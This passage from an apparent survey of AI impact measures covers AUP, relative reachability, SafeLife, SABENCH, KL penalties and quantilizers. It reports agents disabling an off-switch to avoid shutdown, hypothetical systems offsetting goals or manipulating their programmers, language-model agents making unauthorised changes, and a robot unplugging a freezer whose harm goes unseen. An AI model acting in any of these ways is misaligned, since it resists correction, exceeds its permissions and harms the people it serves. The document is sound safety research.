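The last two measures both give the interior push a distance of 0, but they rank the other pushes differently. Relative reachability ranks the push to the wall as worse because it counts lost positions, and that push loses 20 of them. Under a random goal, the push that leaves the crate stuck is worse. The best of 5 positions is nearly as good as the best of 25, so most of the loss comes when the crate can no longer move. Which ranking is right depends on what people want to do with the crate. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others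 and learning the weights from human feedback.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that the penalty would cover avoiding shutdown. If the operators would switch the system off when it did nothing, disabling the off-switch increases what the system can achieve, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalise that increase. In their gridworld with an off-switch, both agents whose measures counted only losses disabled the switch.

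A single-step comparison also fails in that case. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the system stays on, and each later point is worth 0.996 times the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. If the system does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so it loses only 1 point by waiting, and the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1. Rollouts compare staying on with actual shutdown, which makes the penalty large. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

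### Offsetting, stasis and chaos in a powerful system

In *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky raises objections about far more capable systems. He assumes for the sake of argument that the designers have a sensible measure of distance between any two outcomes and a clear definition of doing nothing. He then imagines asking such a system to cure cancer with as little impact as possible.

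Curing cancer would lower the death rate, which is a deviation from the baseline, so the system might offset the cure by killing other people to keep the rate constant. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive but brings back the open-door problem. Krakovna instead suggests including the intended effects in the task reward. Daniel Filan, who interviewed her on AXRP, objected that nobody can list all the good consequences of a cancer cure. She agreed that this was difficult and said a solution might need information about human preferences.

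Yudkowsky also describes incentives for *stasis*, meaning that the system keeps the world on the course it would have taken anyway. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or take control of the weather so that its later actions don't disturb it. AUP partly addresses this, because controlling the weather would help with many goals and so would incur a large penalty. But the system incurs that penalty only once, and control of the weather could reduce the penalty for every later action. Over a long enough future, the total reduction might exceed the initial penalty.

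The third objection is that chaos makes an impact measure permissive. Weather is so sensitive that any action eventually moves every molecule in the atmosphere. If the system is penalised for all that movement whatever it does, the penalty doesn't discourage it from steering a hurricane to where it wants one. Counting only the effects that the system can foresee would exclude accidental storms, but Yudkowsky worries that it would also allow a system to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

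Armstrong and Levinstein respond to chaos by comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. In their example, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a fickle voter, who then decides a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the choice of food barely changes the probability of either result. Lindner and colleagues recommend the same approach, though they knew of no method that had implemented it.

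Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that probabilities create a difficulty. Suppose there is a 10% chance on any given day that a customer comes in and eats the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone whether or not the customer would come. But an agent that always turns the customer away and throws out the sushi on a random 10% of days produces the same probability of missing sushi as an agent that does nothing. To catch this, the measure has to compare what happened on a particular day with what would have happened that day if the agent had done nothing, a comparison that chaos makes unreliable.

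Yudkowsky also reports a problem Armstrong found when each of two AIs will take over a task if the other stops. Each can reason that the work would get done without it, so its own impact is almost nothing, even if their joint impact is enormous. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but describe this as a patch for one particular problem.

### When every action changes everything

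The penalty can saturate without any change to its formula, because the system's model of the world improves. Suppose the penalty is the number of variables that a plan affects. During training, the system has a crude model with 20 variables. A careful plan has a reward of 8 and affects 2 variables, while a destructive plan has a reward of 10 and affects 15. With λ = 1, the totals are 6 and −5, so the system chooses the careful plan and the measure passes its tests.

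Later, the system learns some physics, and its model now has a million variables. Both plans affect all of them, because even small objects exert gravity on distant ones. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* gives the example of a one-gram mass on Earth, whose gravity accelerates the Moon by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. The totals are 8 − 1,000,000 and 10 − 1,000,000, so the destructive plan scores 2 points higher. A higher λ lowers both totals equally, so it cannot change which plan ranks first.

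Doing nothing always has zero distance from an inaction baseline. Suppose both plans reach the maximum distance of 1. Then no value of λ makes the system choose the careful plan. If λ is above 10, both plans have negative totals and the system does nothing. If λ is below 10, the destructive plan has a positive total and beats the careful one.

Lindner and colleagues note that designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the system behaves as they want. In this example, they would go straight from an idle system to a destructive one. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly warn that an AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and become dangerous at the next, and that there may be no safe setting in between. Designers can easily see that an idle system has failed, which pushes them to lower λ, but they may not notice the failure at the lower setting.

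*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP's penalty from estimates of attainable reward to arbitrary scoring functions, and automatically adjusts λ during use to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could help when the only problem is that λ is too low. But if the penalty is the same for every action, adjusting λ can only switch the system between acting without restraint and not acting at all.

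The gridworld experiments contain a small example of saturation. In the sushi restaurant, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the unreachability of that state is always 1 and the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choices. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with this penalty still passed the test by leaving the sushi alone, much like agents with no penalty, because the task gave them no reason to touch it. The penalty failed in the world with the box, where the agent needed it to avoid harm.

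The remedies are all partial. Limiting the system's ability to predict would prevent saturation, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a system needs to predict side effects to avoid them. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer coarse variables, such as a whole county's electricity use instead of the AI's. But chaotic effects can show up in coarse variables too, and an advanced system may replace the variables its designers chose. A measure based on the size of changes gives the pull on the Moon almost no weight, but small changes in a chaotic system grow into large ones.

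Measures of lost options may work better. If one auxiliary goal is to have an intact vase, breaking the vase makes that goal harder to achieve, regardless of how the air molecules move. This works only if the auxiliary goals concern things like vases, but a goal drawn at random from all possible states of the real world might mostly concern air molecules. Turner and colleagues expect random goals to work because many goals depend on the same abilities. Their gridworld experiments don't test this, because gridworlds have no air molecules. The next section covers results with larger worlds and trained measures.

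Designers could detect saturation by recording the penalties of both the rejected plans and the chosen one. If these penalties are nearly equal, they have stopped influencing the choice.

### Can a measure of impact avoid judgments of value?

*Safe impact measure* states two requirements. The measure must register every change to anything people might care about, so that no action with a low measured impact can destroy a lot of value. It must also give at least some plans a low score. A saturated measure, which gives every plan a high score, fails the second requirement because it can't distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones. People disagree about whether a measure can meet both requirements without containing judgments about what is good.

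The argument that an impact measure can be defined without reference to human values is that "impact on everything" is at least as large as "impact on everything people value", and may be much simpler to define. Arbital adds a thought experiment in which aliens whose minds make decisions in nonhuman ways try to build a safe impact measure. It seems easy to imagine that people would consider the result safe too. Turner and colleagues provide some experimental support, since as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds.

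In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay. They prove that until then, its best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue the objectives it might turn out to have. This gives a theoretical basis for preserving options in general, though they did not derive attainable utility preservation (AUP) from it. They also call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

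They also tested how well AUP preserves options for unknown goals. They trained an AUP agent and an ordinary agent, gave each a new objective after ten steps, and compared their results across 1,000 random objectives. In a world with a crate, the AUP agent did better on 78% of the objectives. In a world where the agent could bump into a pedestrian, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed. In both worlds, it did far better on the objective that penalised the side effect itself.

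Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of a chemical plant run by an AI that maximises production but is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste, while another produces more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, and lowering it doesn't change which reaction the AI chooses.

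The concept of *low impact* has a similar difficulty. If people ask an AI to paint all cars pink, they want the owners to notice, but they don't want the paint to contain tiny self-replicating machines. Both are consequences of completing the task. The obvious difference is that people are happy with one and not the other, which is a value judgment. Arbital leaves open whether a more abstract difference would work, such as how unusual a consequence is among all the ways of painting a car.

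The two sides partly have different requirements in mind. An upper bound addresses missed harm. A value-free measure could keep all the plant's emissions close to zero, including the oxygen, but then the plant would be safe and hardly run. To let it run, the designers have to penalise some changes less than others, which requires knowing which waste is toxic. This fits Krakovna's view on AXRP that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

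Krakovna doesn't consider this fatal, because designers can build preferences into the variables that describe the world or into the weights on different options. She is not certain that this is easier than teaching a system everything people value. She also sees an advantage in keeping the penalty as a separate part of the reward, because people could then inspect it more easily.

Yudkowsky suggests a use that requires less of the measure. For each plan, the system could list all the large effects in order of size and ask its operators whether they are acceptable, instead of deciding this itself. The measure would still have to catch every effect that people would consider large, and the list would have to be short enough for someone to read.

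## What goes wrong when an impact measure is learned?

A program can compute exactly which positions a crate can still reach in a room of 25 cells. Relative reachability, the impact measure that counts lost states, needs a reachability value for every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs. For larger worlds, designers therefore train networks to estimate reachability or attainable reward from experience, and use the estimates in the penalty instead of exact values. The distance then also depends on the training data and on how well the networks learned from it.

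### The SafeLife experiment

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game for studying side effects. Its board follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life: a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. A single change can therefore spread across the board. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn no points, often stand in the agent's way and break easily.

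In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife to test a learned version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well a system could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers shrank the resulting pictures of the board, converted them to greyscale and used them to train an autoencoder. In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses each picture into a few numbers, here just one, and a second network is trained to rebuild the picture from them. The researchers kept only the encoder.

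They then used the encoder's number as the reward for an auxiliary goal, and trained a value network for a million steps to estimate how much of that reward the agent could collect after each possible action. Finally, they froze the value network and trained a new agent on the real task for 3.9 million steps. At each step, they reduced this agent's reward by λ times the difference between the network's estimates for the agent's action and for doing nothing. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

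The table compares the AUP agent with an agent that had no penalty. In the "append" tasks the agent builds patterns, and in the "prune" task it removes them. The "still" boards don't change until the agent touches something, while the "spawn" boards contain cells that randomly produce new yellow life. The last column describes a third agent, which was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value.

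| Task | AUP: side effects as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP: reward compared with the unpenalised agent | Penalty on plain state change |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

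On two of the three still tasks, the crude penalty on state change prevented more damage than AUP did. Turner and colleagues explain that when nothing moves on its own, the number of changed cells closely tracks the damage. On the spawn boards, where the world changes constantly, the agent with this penalty wandered without achieving anything. A developer who tested only on still boards might have picked the wrong measure.

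The results also varied with the levels. In a second series on append-still-easy, the AUP agent with default settings had just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, compared with 27.8% in the main run. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, and in the main experiment the researchers tested the agents only on their training levels. Even so, AUP's worst setting did better than no penalty for every number of levels, including in a series where each episode took place on a new level.

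Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the earlier gridworlds, so the researchers were surprised when four or eight goals worked poorly in SafeLife. Encoders that produced more numbers also tended to do worse, presumably because the value network learned the resulting rewards badly. A larger set of goals should cover more kinds of damage if their values are exact, but when a network has to learn those values, each extra goal can also introduce more error.

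When λ rose to 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving entirely. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty becomes too costly before the agent has had time to adapt. Errors in the value network could contribute too. Doing nothing always has a penalty of exactly zero, because the formula subtracts the estimate for doing nothing from itself, whereas every other action picks up the network's errors. Suppose that these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and are independent from one action to the next. A harmless action then has an average penalty of 1.13, and an action that really changes the attainable reward by 0.5 has an average penalty of 1.20. A higher λ makes all movement expensive but hardly steers the agent towards the harmless action. (If the network makes the same error for every action in a state, the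 error cancels out.)

### The score that the agent never received

The percentages in the table come from a separate score that was not used in training. Wainwright and Eckersley compute it by running a copy of the board without the agent for as long as the episode lasted. They then record the next 1,000 states of both boards, average each board's states, and calculate how much work it would take to turn one arrangement of green cells into the other. Moving a cell by x squares counts as tanh(x/5) units of work, so moving it two squares counts as 0.38 and moving it ten counts as 0.96. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Averaging over many states keeps random flickering from counting as damage.

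Wainwright and Eckersley say it would be cheating to train an agent on this score, or on any penalty that singles out green cells. The test is meant to show whether an agent avoids harm that nobody described to it.

In prune-still-easy, the AUP agent earned as much as the unpenalised agent, but three quarters of the damage still happened with the penalty in place. Without the hidden score, a developer would have had little reason to worry. Such a score generally doesn't exist outside a benchmark. If the developers of a household robot could compute the true damage after each episode, they would use that number as the penalty instead of learning one.

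The score is also a distance that somebody chose, and a different choice would change the 27.8% figure. The score ignores damage to yellow patterns, and its authors call it somewhat ad hoc. It is reasonable for a game whose designers decided that green patterns are the fragile ones.

### Does measuring abilities avoid the choice of representation?

One argument for AUP is that it doesn't depend on how anyone represents the world, because it compares what the agent can achieve instead of counting changed variables. This is correct when the values are exact and the goals are fixed, since renaming the states doesn't change how much reward an agent can collect.

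The SafeLife version depends on a representation again, because the encoder defines the auxiliary goal. Two boards earn the same auxiliary reward if the encoder assigns them the same number, however else they differ. The encoder worked from brightness values, so a red pattern and a green pattern of equal brightness would have been identical inputs, even though one was the agent's target and the agent should have left the other alone.

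Turner and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels. On prune-still-easy, this version caused as many side effects as using no penalty. On append-spawn, it removed 48% of side effects, compared with 61% for the version with the encoder. Both versions use the same definition of AUP but represent the board differently. They also used different values of λ, so the representation may not account for the whole gap.

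AUP can still catch some damage that the encoder misses. If a robot spills water on its own motor, it loses the ability to pursue almost any goal, including goals unrelated to water. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single auxiliary goal worked so well in SafeLife for a similar reason, because destroying patterns may reduce what the agent can achieve under a wide range of goals. But a robot that ruins a painting can vacuum as well as before, so AUP catches this kind of damage only if some auxiliary goal involves paintings. In the learned version, that depends on the encoder.

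The value network also gives little weight to delayed effects, and damage on a SafeLife board can take a while to spread. The SafeLife agents used a discount factor of 0.97, which means that each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 3%. If a disturbance affects the auxiliary reward only after 100 steps, that effect has a weight of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The learned distance in AUP consists of an encoder and a value network, and either can be wrong. The scoring functions in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* can also be wrong, and the paper's guarantee helps only if somebody notices the damage and labels it undesirable.

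### Learning what can be undone

Other researchers have tried to learn irreversibility directly. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network h that gives every state one number, which should be higher for states that tend to come later. An agent collects experience by acting at random, and training looks for the h that maximises

E[ h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t) ]

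which is the average increase per step, together with a term that stops h from growing without limit. If the agent moves back and forth between two rooms equally often, both rooms get the same number. If vases break and never mend, states with more broken vases get higher numbers. The agent then pays for every increase:

r̂_t = r_t − β · max( h(s_t) − h(s_{t−1}), 0 )

Here r_t is the ordinary reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Ideally, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. Unlike relative reachability, the method also doesn't need a model of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

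Without that model, the formula penalizes the agent for every irreversible change between two steps, whether or not the agent caused it. A candle that burns down raises h at each step, so the agent could reduce its penalty by blowing the candle out. A starting-state baseline causes the same interference.

The learned h also depends on whose behaviour produced the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings from such a workshop, broken vases come first and whole ones later, so h assigns whole vases the higher value. Training an agent with this h would penalise it for mending a vase but not for breaking one. Testing h on more recordings from the same workshop would not reveal the problem, because h would predict the order of events in them very well.

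Rahaman and colleagues avoid this by having the agent act at random, since random movements rarely repair a vase. They acknowledge that this agent explores complicated environments poorly. It may never open a cupboard of china, for example, in which case h contains no information about broken china. Because h reflects how often things happen, a change that takes skill to reverse, such as locking a door with a key, can look permanent.

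Because h is a single number per state, it can also miss irreversible changes. Suppose a room has two vases. The state with only the left vase broken and the state with only the right one broken may have the same h, so the measured distance between them is zero, although no sequence of actions leads from one to the other. Rahaman and colleagues warn that while states connected by reversible changes get equal values of h, equal values don't prove that a change is reversible.

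Another way to learn reversibility is to show a network two observations and train it to predict which came first. If it does no better than chance, the change between them can probably be undone. If it is always right, the change may be permanent. But people may always switch on the kitchen light before they fill the kettle, and both actions are easy to undo. The network would predict their order correctly every time, so a penalty based on its predictions would wrongly treat them as irreversible. A clock on the wall could cause the same error, because the network could read the order from it.

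Rahaman and colleagues discuss an earlier network by Savinov and colleagues, which estimates whether an agent could get between two states within a certain number of steps. The network doesn't distinguish going from the first state to the second from going back, so it would have the symmetry error if used as a safety measure.

### Future tasks, with exact and learned values

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, provide a rare direct comparison between an exact impact measure and a learned one. Their agent gets a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still do well on a future task drawn at random. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and its value to the agent is

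γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need from the actual state, n′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing until then, and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and n′ is 10. If the agent needs 14 steps, the task is worth 0.87. If it needs 5, the task is worth 0.90, the same as for 10 steps, so the agent gains nothing by making future tasks easier than they would have been. If it has broken a vase that the task requires, the task is worth 0. Tasks that would have become impossible anyway are also worth 0, so the agent has no reason to rescue the sushi from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance this bonus creates no incentive to interfere, and that it has the same effect as relative reachability.

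They tested the bonus in small gridworlds. One version computed the values exactly, and the other estimated them with a network that represents the current state with five numbers and the goal with another five. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent can get boxes stuck while collecting coins.

| World | No bonus | Exact values | Learned values |
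|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

The learned bonus prevented most of the damage. But even in the vase world, where the agent only has to walk around a vase, learning the values reintroduced a fault that the exact measure didn't have. The network may not account for the whole difference, because the learned version also used a different γ and, in the world with two coins, a tenth as many training episodes. In the world with three coins, the exact method needed more memory than the computer had, so only the learned version was available.

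The spread of the results suggests that these faults may occur in some training runs and not others. Krakovna and colleagues trained 50 agents on learned values in each world, and reported 0.12 ± 0.05 side effects for the vase. If the second number is a standard error, this is about what one would expect if six of the 50 agents broke the vase in every episode and the other 44 never did. That would fit the set-up, since the agents had stopped exploring by the time of the measurement. In that case, a developer who trained one such agent and tested it thoroughly would have an 88% chance of finding nothing wrong, and retraining with the same code could still produce an agent that breaks the vase.

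The network also learned its values from 10 goals at a time, sampled from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited. Visited states are easy to collect and certain to be possible. But if the agent rarely comes near the china cupboard, few of those goals will involve the china, and the network will get little training in estimating values for goals that do.

### How large an error changes the plan?

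In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) examine how sensitive an agent's behaviour is to the choice of distance. They study *distance-impact penalties*, which are based on a distance between states and whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which a misspecified penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, and they bound the error when it doesn't. In their gridworld experiments, the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agent complete its task.

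A penalty can depend on the final state alone if each increase in distance from the baseline adds to it and each decrease subtracts from it. Suppose the distance goes from 0 to 3, then to 5 and back to 1, and all steps count equally. The total penalty is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which is the final distance. The agent can therefore move a crate out of the way and put it back with no net penalty. However, delayed harm adds no penalty if it appears only after the episode has ended.

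With this kind of penalty, a learned distance that is too large by the same amount for every possible ending doesn't change the agent's choice, because all plans lose equally. Other errors can change the choice. If the learned distance is never wrong by more than ε for any ending the agent could bring about, it can make the chosen plan look better by at most λε and the best plan look worse by at most λε. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2λε worse than the best one. If λ is 5 and ε is 0.1, the loss is at most 1.

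The limit on the loss depends on the largest error in the distance, while ordinary tests mostly estimate the average error. If the distance is accurate to within 0.1 for 999 endings and wrong by 50 for the remaining one, the average error is at most 0.15, but the limit is 2 × 5 × 50, or 500, which is too high to be reassuring. To use this limit, a developer has to know that no reachable ending has a large error, and a learned encoder doesn't guarantee this.

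### Side effects of language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks in which language-model agents use software tools to handle email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models attempted each task once, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all now have newer successors. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal.

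The second figure needs care because the request is ambiguous in 45 of the tasks. For instance, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when there are two such emails. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the benchmark sets no goal for these tasks and counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change.

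As in SafeLife, the task score was a poor indicator of the harm. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in similar shares of their runs (88.1% and 87.6%), but unauthorised changes occurred in 7.5% of GPT-5.4's runs and 23.9% of DeepSeek V3.2's.

SABENCH uses lists of permitted changes instead of a distance. For each task, its designers listed what the request allows, such as cancelling one meeting in a weekly series. A program extracts every change the agent made, removes the permitted ones and a few kinds of routine bookkeeping, and counts whatever remains as a side effect. If the agent cancels the whole series, the program reports exactly which change wasn't permitted.

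Many of these cases would be hard to catch with a distance between states. Forwarding the right email and forwarding the wrong one both add a single message to the outbox, so both are about equally far from a world in which the agent did nothing. One of them is wrong because of what the user requested, and a measure of how much the mailbox changed doesn't include that request. A list of permissions also avoids the problem that made general penalties attractive, which is that nobody can list all possible harms. The designers list what the agent may do, and everything else counts as a violation.

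This works because office software records every change as a separate entry that a program can check. A kitchen robot moves air, dust and crumbs with every action, and no one could write a list that permits all of that and still forbids opening the gas tap. Somebody also has to write the list for each request. For SABENCH, the designers built 47 templates by hand to do this, but a deployed assistant receives requests that nobody has prepared for.

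The rules also treat all violations alike, so a superfluous comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a confidential email to a customer. A good distance measure would give the more serious violation a larger value, although the benchmark separately reports that 7.6% of runs had unauthorised effects outside the organisation. Applying the rules also involves judgment. Three people checked a sample of changes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but they reached no clear majority on some others.

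When a stricter prompt required confirmation before changes, violations fell by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of tasks completed also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. As with an overly strict impact penalty, this loss could lead users to relax the instructions.

### From a missing plug to spoiled samples

Suppose a laboratory trains a cleaning robot by the SafeLife method. The robot first drives around at random while an encoder learns to summarise small greyscale pictures of the room. The sample freezer is plugged in throughout, so the encoder leaves the plug out of its summaries, just as the tea robot's encoder left out the gas tap. The auxiliary goal mostly concerns chairs and lights.

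The value network then learns to estimate how well the robot could pursue this goal after each action. Moving a chair changes the estimate by 0.5, but unplugging the freezer changes it by only 0.02, because the robot can rearrange chairs and lights just as well with a warm freezer in the room. The measure passes the developers' test on new recordings from the same laboratory, where large rearrangements of the furniture get large penalties and small ones get small penalties.

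One evening the robot needs a socket for its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor is worth 3 points. The free socket is behind a chair, and the time to reach it subtracts 0.3 points. With λ at 1, using the free socket scores 3 − 0.3 − 0.5, or 2.2, and using the freezer's socket scores 3 − 0.02, or 2.98. The robot unplugs the freezer and cleans through the night. It plugs the freezer back in before morning because its routine requires it to leave the room as it was.

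The samples have thawed and refrozen, but they look the same as before. The log shows a clean floor and an unusually low penalty. When an experiment fails weeks later, the researchers suspect a bad batch of chemicals.

Raising λ as a precaution would not have saved the samples. At λ = 10, the free socket scores −2.3 and the freezer's socket still scores 2.8. The robot would keep unplugging the freezer until λ passed 150, and then it would stop cleaning altogether.

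## Does staying close to a trusted policy keep a system safe?

The cleaning robot unplugged the freezer because its encoder had left the plug out of its summaries of the room. Designers can avoid the need for summaries by comparing the system's behaviour with a trusted policy's and requiring the two to be similar. If the laboratory's cleaners never unplug the freezer, a robot that stays close to their behaviour shouldn't either, even if the designers don't know why the plug matters.

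### The KL penalty

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, especially on answers unlike those it was trained on, so developers can add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as

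maximise E[U(π)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy, U is the reward model's score and β is the weight of the penalty. The divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms, its unit is called the *nat*.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy under this objective:

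π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( U(y) / β )

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward 0.1 higher than another's gets a factor about 2.7 times as large. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million then needs a reward 1.38 higher than all the others to become as likely as the rest combined. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief that the reward updates. An answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

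### What counts as near

The KL divergence between two given models is exactly defined. But the reference model is learned, and its probabilities determine which behaviour counts as close to it.

Suppose someone asks for the dose of a medicine, and the correct answer is 5 mg. The reference model usually answers correctly, but 2% of the time it says 50 mg. A policy that always says 50 mg has a divergence from the reference of ln(50), or 3.9 nats. A policy that always gives the correct dose in rhyming verse, which the reference does once in a billion answers, has a divergence of 20.7 nats. The overdose policy is therefore measured as closer to the reference, even though its advice is much worse for the patient.

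*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws a similar warning from its experiments. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, while very small, well-aimed changes could alter the policy's behaviour substantially.

The KL divergence still has an important advantage over some alternatives, because it is infinite if a system has any chance of doing something the trusted policy never does. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, so a limit of 0.01 on it would let a system do something in 1% of cases that the trusted policy never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the flawed reward. This holds even if the reference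 is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

### The price of a rare act

An *episode* is one complete run of a task, such as a whole conversation. Its KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over how the episode might go, so a policy can divide the total allowed divergence among the steps in any way. Always performing an act that the reference policy performs with probability one in a million adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. Under a limit of 20 nats, that leaves about 6.2 nats for other changes.

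The same budget of 20 nats can look strict when developers express it per word, because it averages only 0.01 nats per word over a 2,000-word episode. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total.

Performing the act only occasionally is much cheaper. If the reference probability is p and the new policy raises it to a, leaving the rest of its behaviour in proportion, the divergence is

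a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln( (1 − a)/(1 − p) )

If p is one in a million and a is 1%, this is about 0.08 nats. Making the act 10,000 times as common therefore uses only about 0.4% of a 20-nat budget.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits every such increase directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted policy by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction q. If q is 0.01, it samples from the top 1% of trusted behaviour.

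Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a. The quantilizer removes every action below the cut-off and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability remains.) Its probability Q(a) for any action therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

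Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the trusted policy's expected cost. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, even if nobody knows what the cost is. With q = 0.01, if the trusted policy causes a disaster in one of every million tasks on average, the quantilizer causes it in at most one of every ten thousand.

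Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy is a weaker safeguard than limiting how much more likely each action can become, as a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, so its divergence is at most ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. But another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could perform an act in 38% of episodes that the trusted policy performs in only one in a million.

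*Best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one, gives a similar guarantee. Because it chooses from only n draws, no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under that model. Its divergence from the reference model is ln n − (n − 1)/n by the standard calculation, or 3.6 nats for n = 100.

The quantilizer's guarantee requires that the hidden cost is never negative. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the trusted policy's expected cost is zero. If the reward ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee extends to hidden benefits of limited size, with a correction for that size. If hidden benefits and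 harms can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the trusted policy has a guarantee.

Repetition also weakens the protection. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100 under the trusted policy, so the probability of all three is 1 in 1,000,000. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.1 can raise the probability of each step to 1 in 10, and the probability of disaster to 1 in 1,000. To keep the original guarantee, it would have to choose whole plans at once. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

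Carey tested approximate quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a robot that should hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward. The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Theory had predicted the best result in a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, so the guarantee may not hold exactly in practice.

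### When more optimisation starts to hurt

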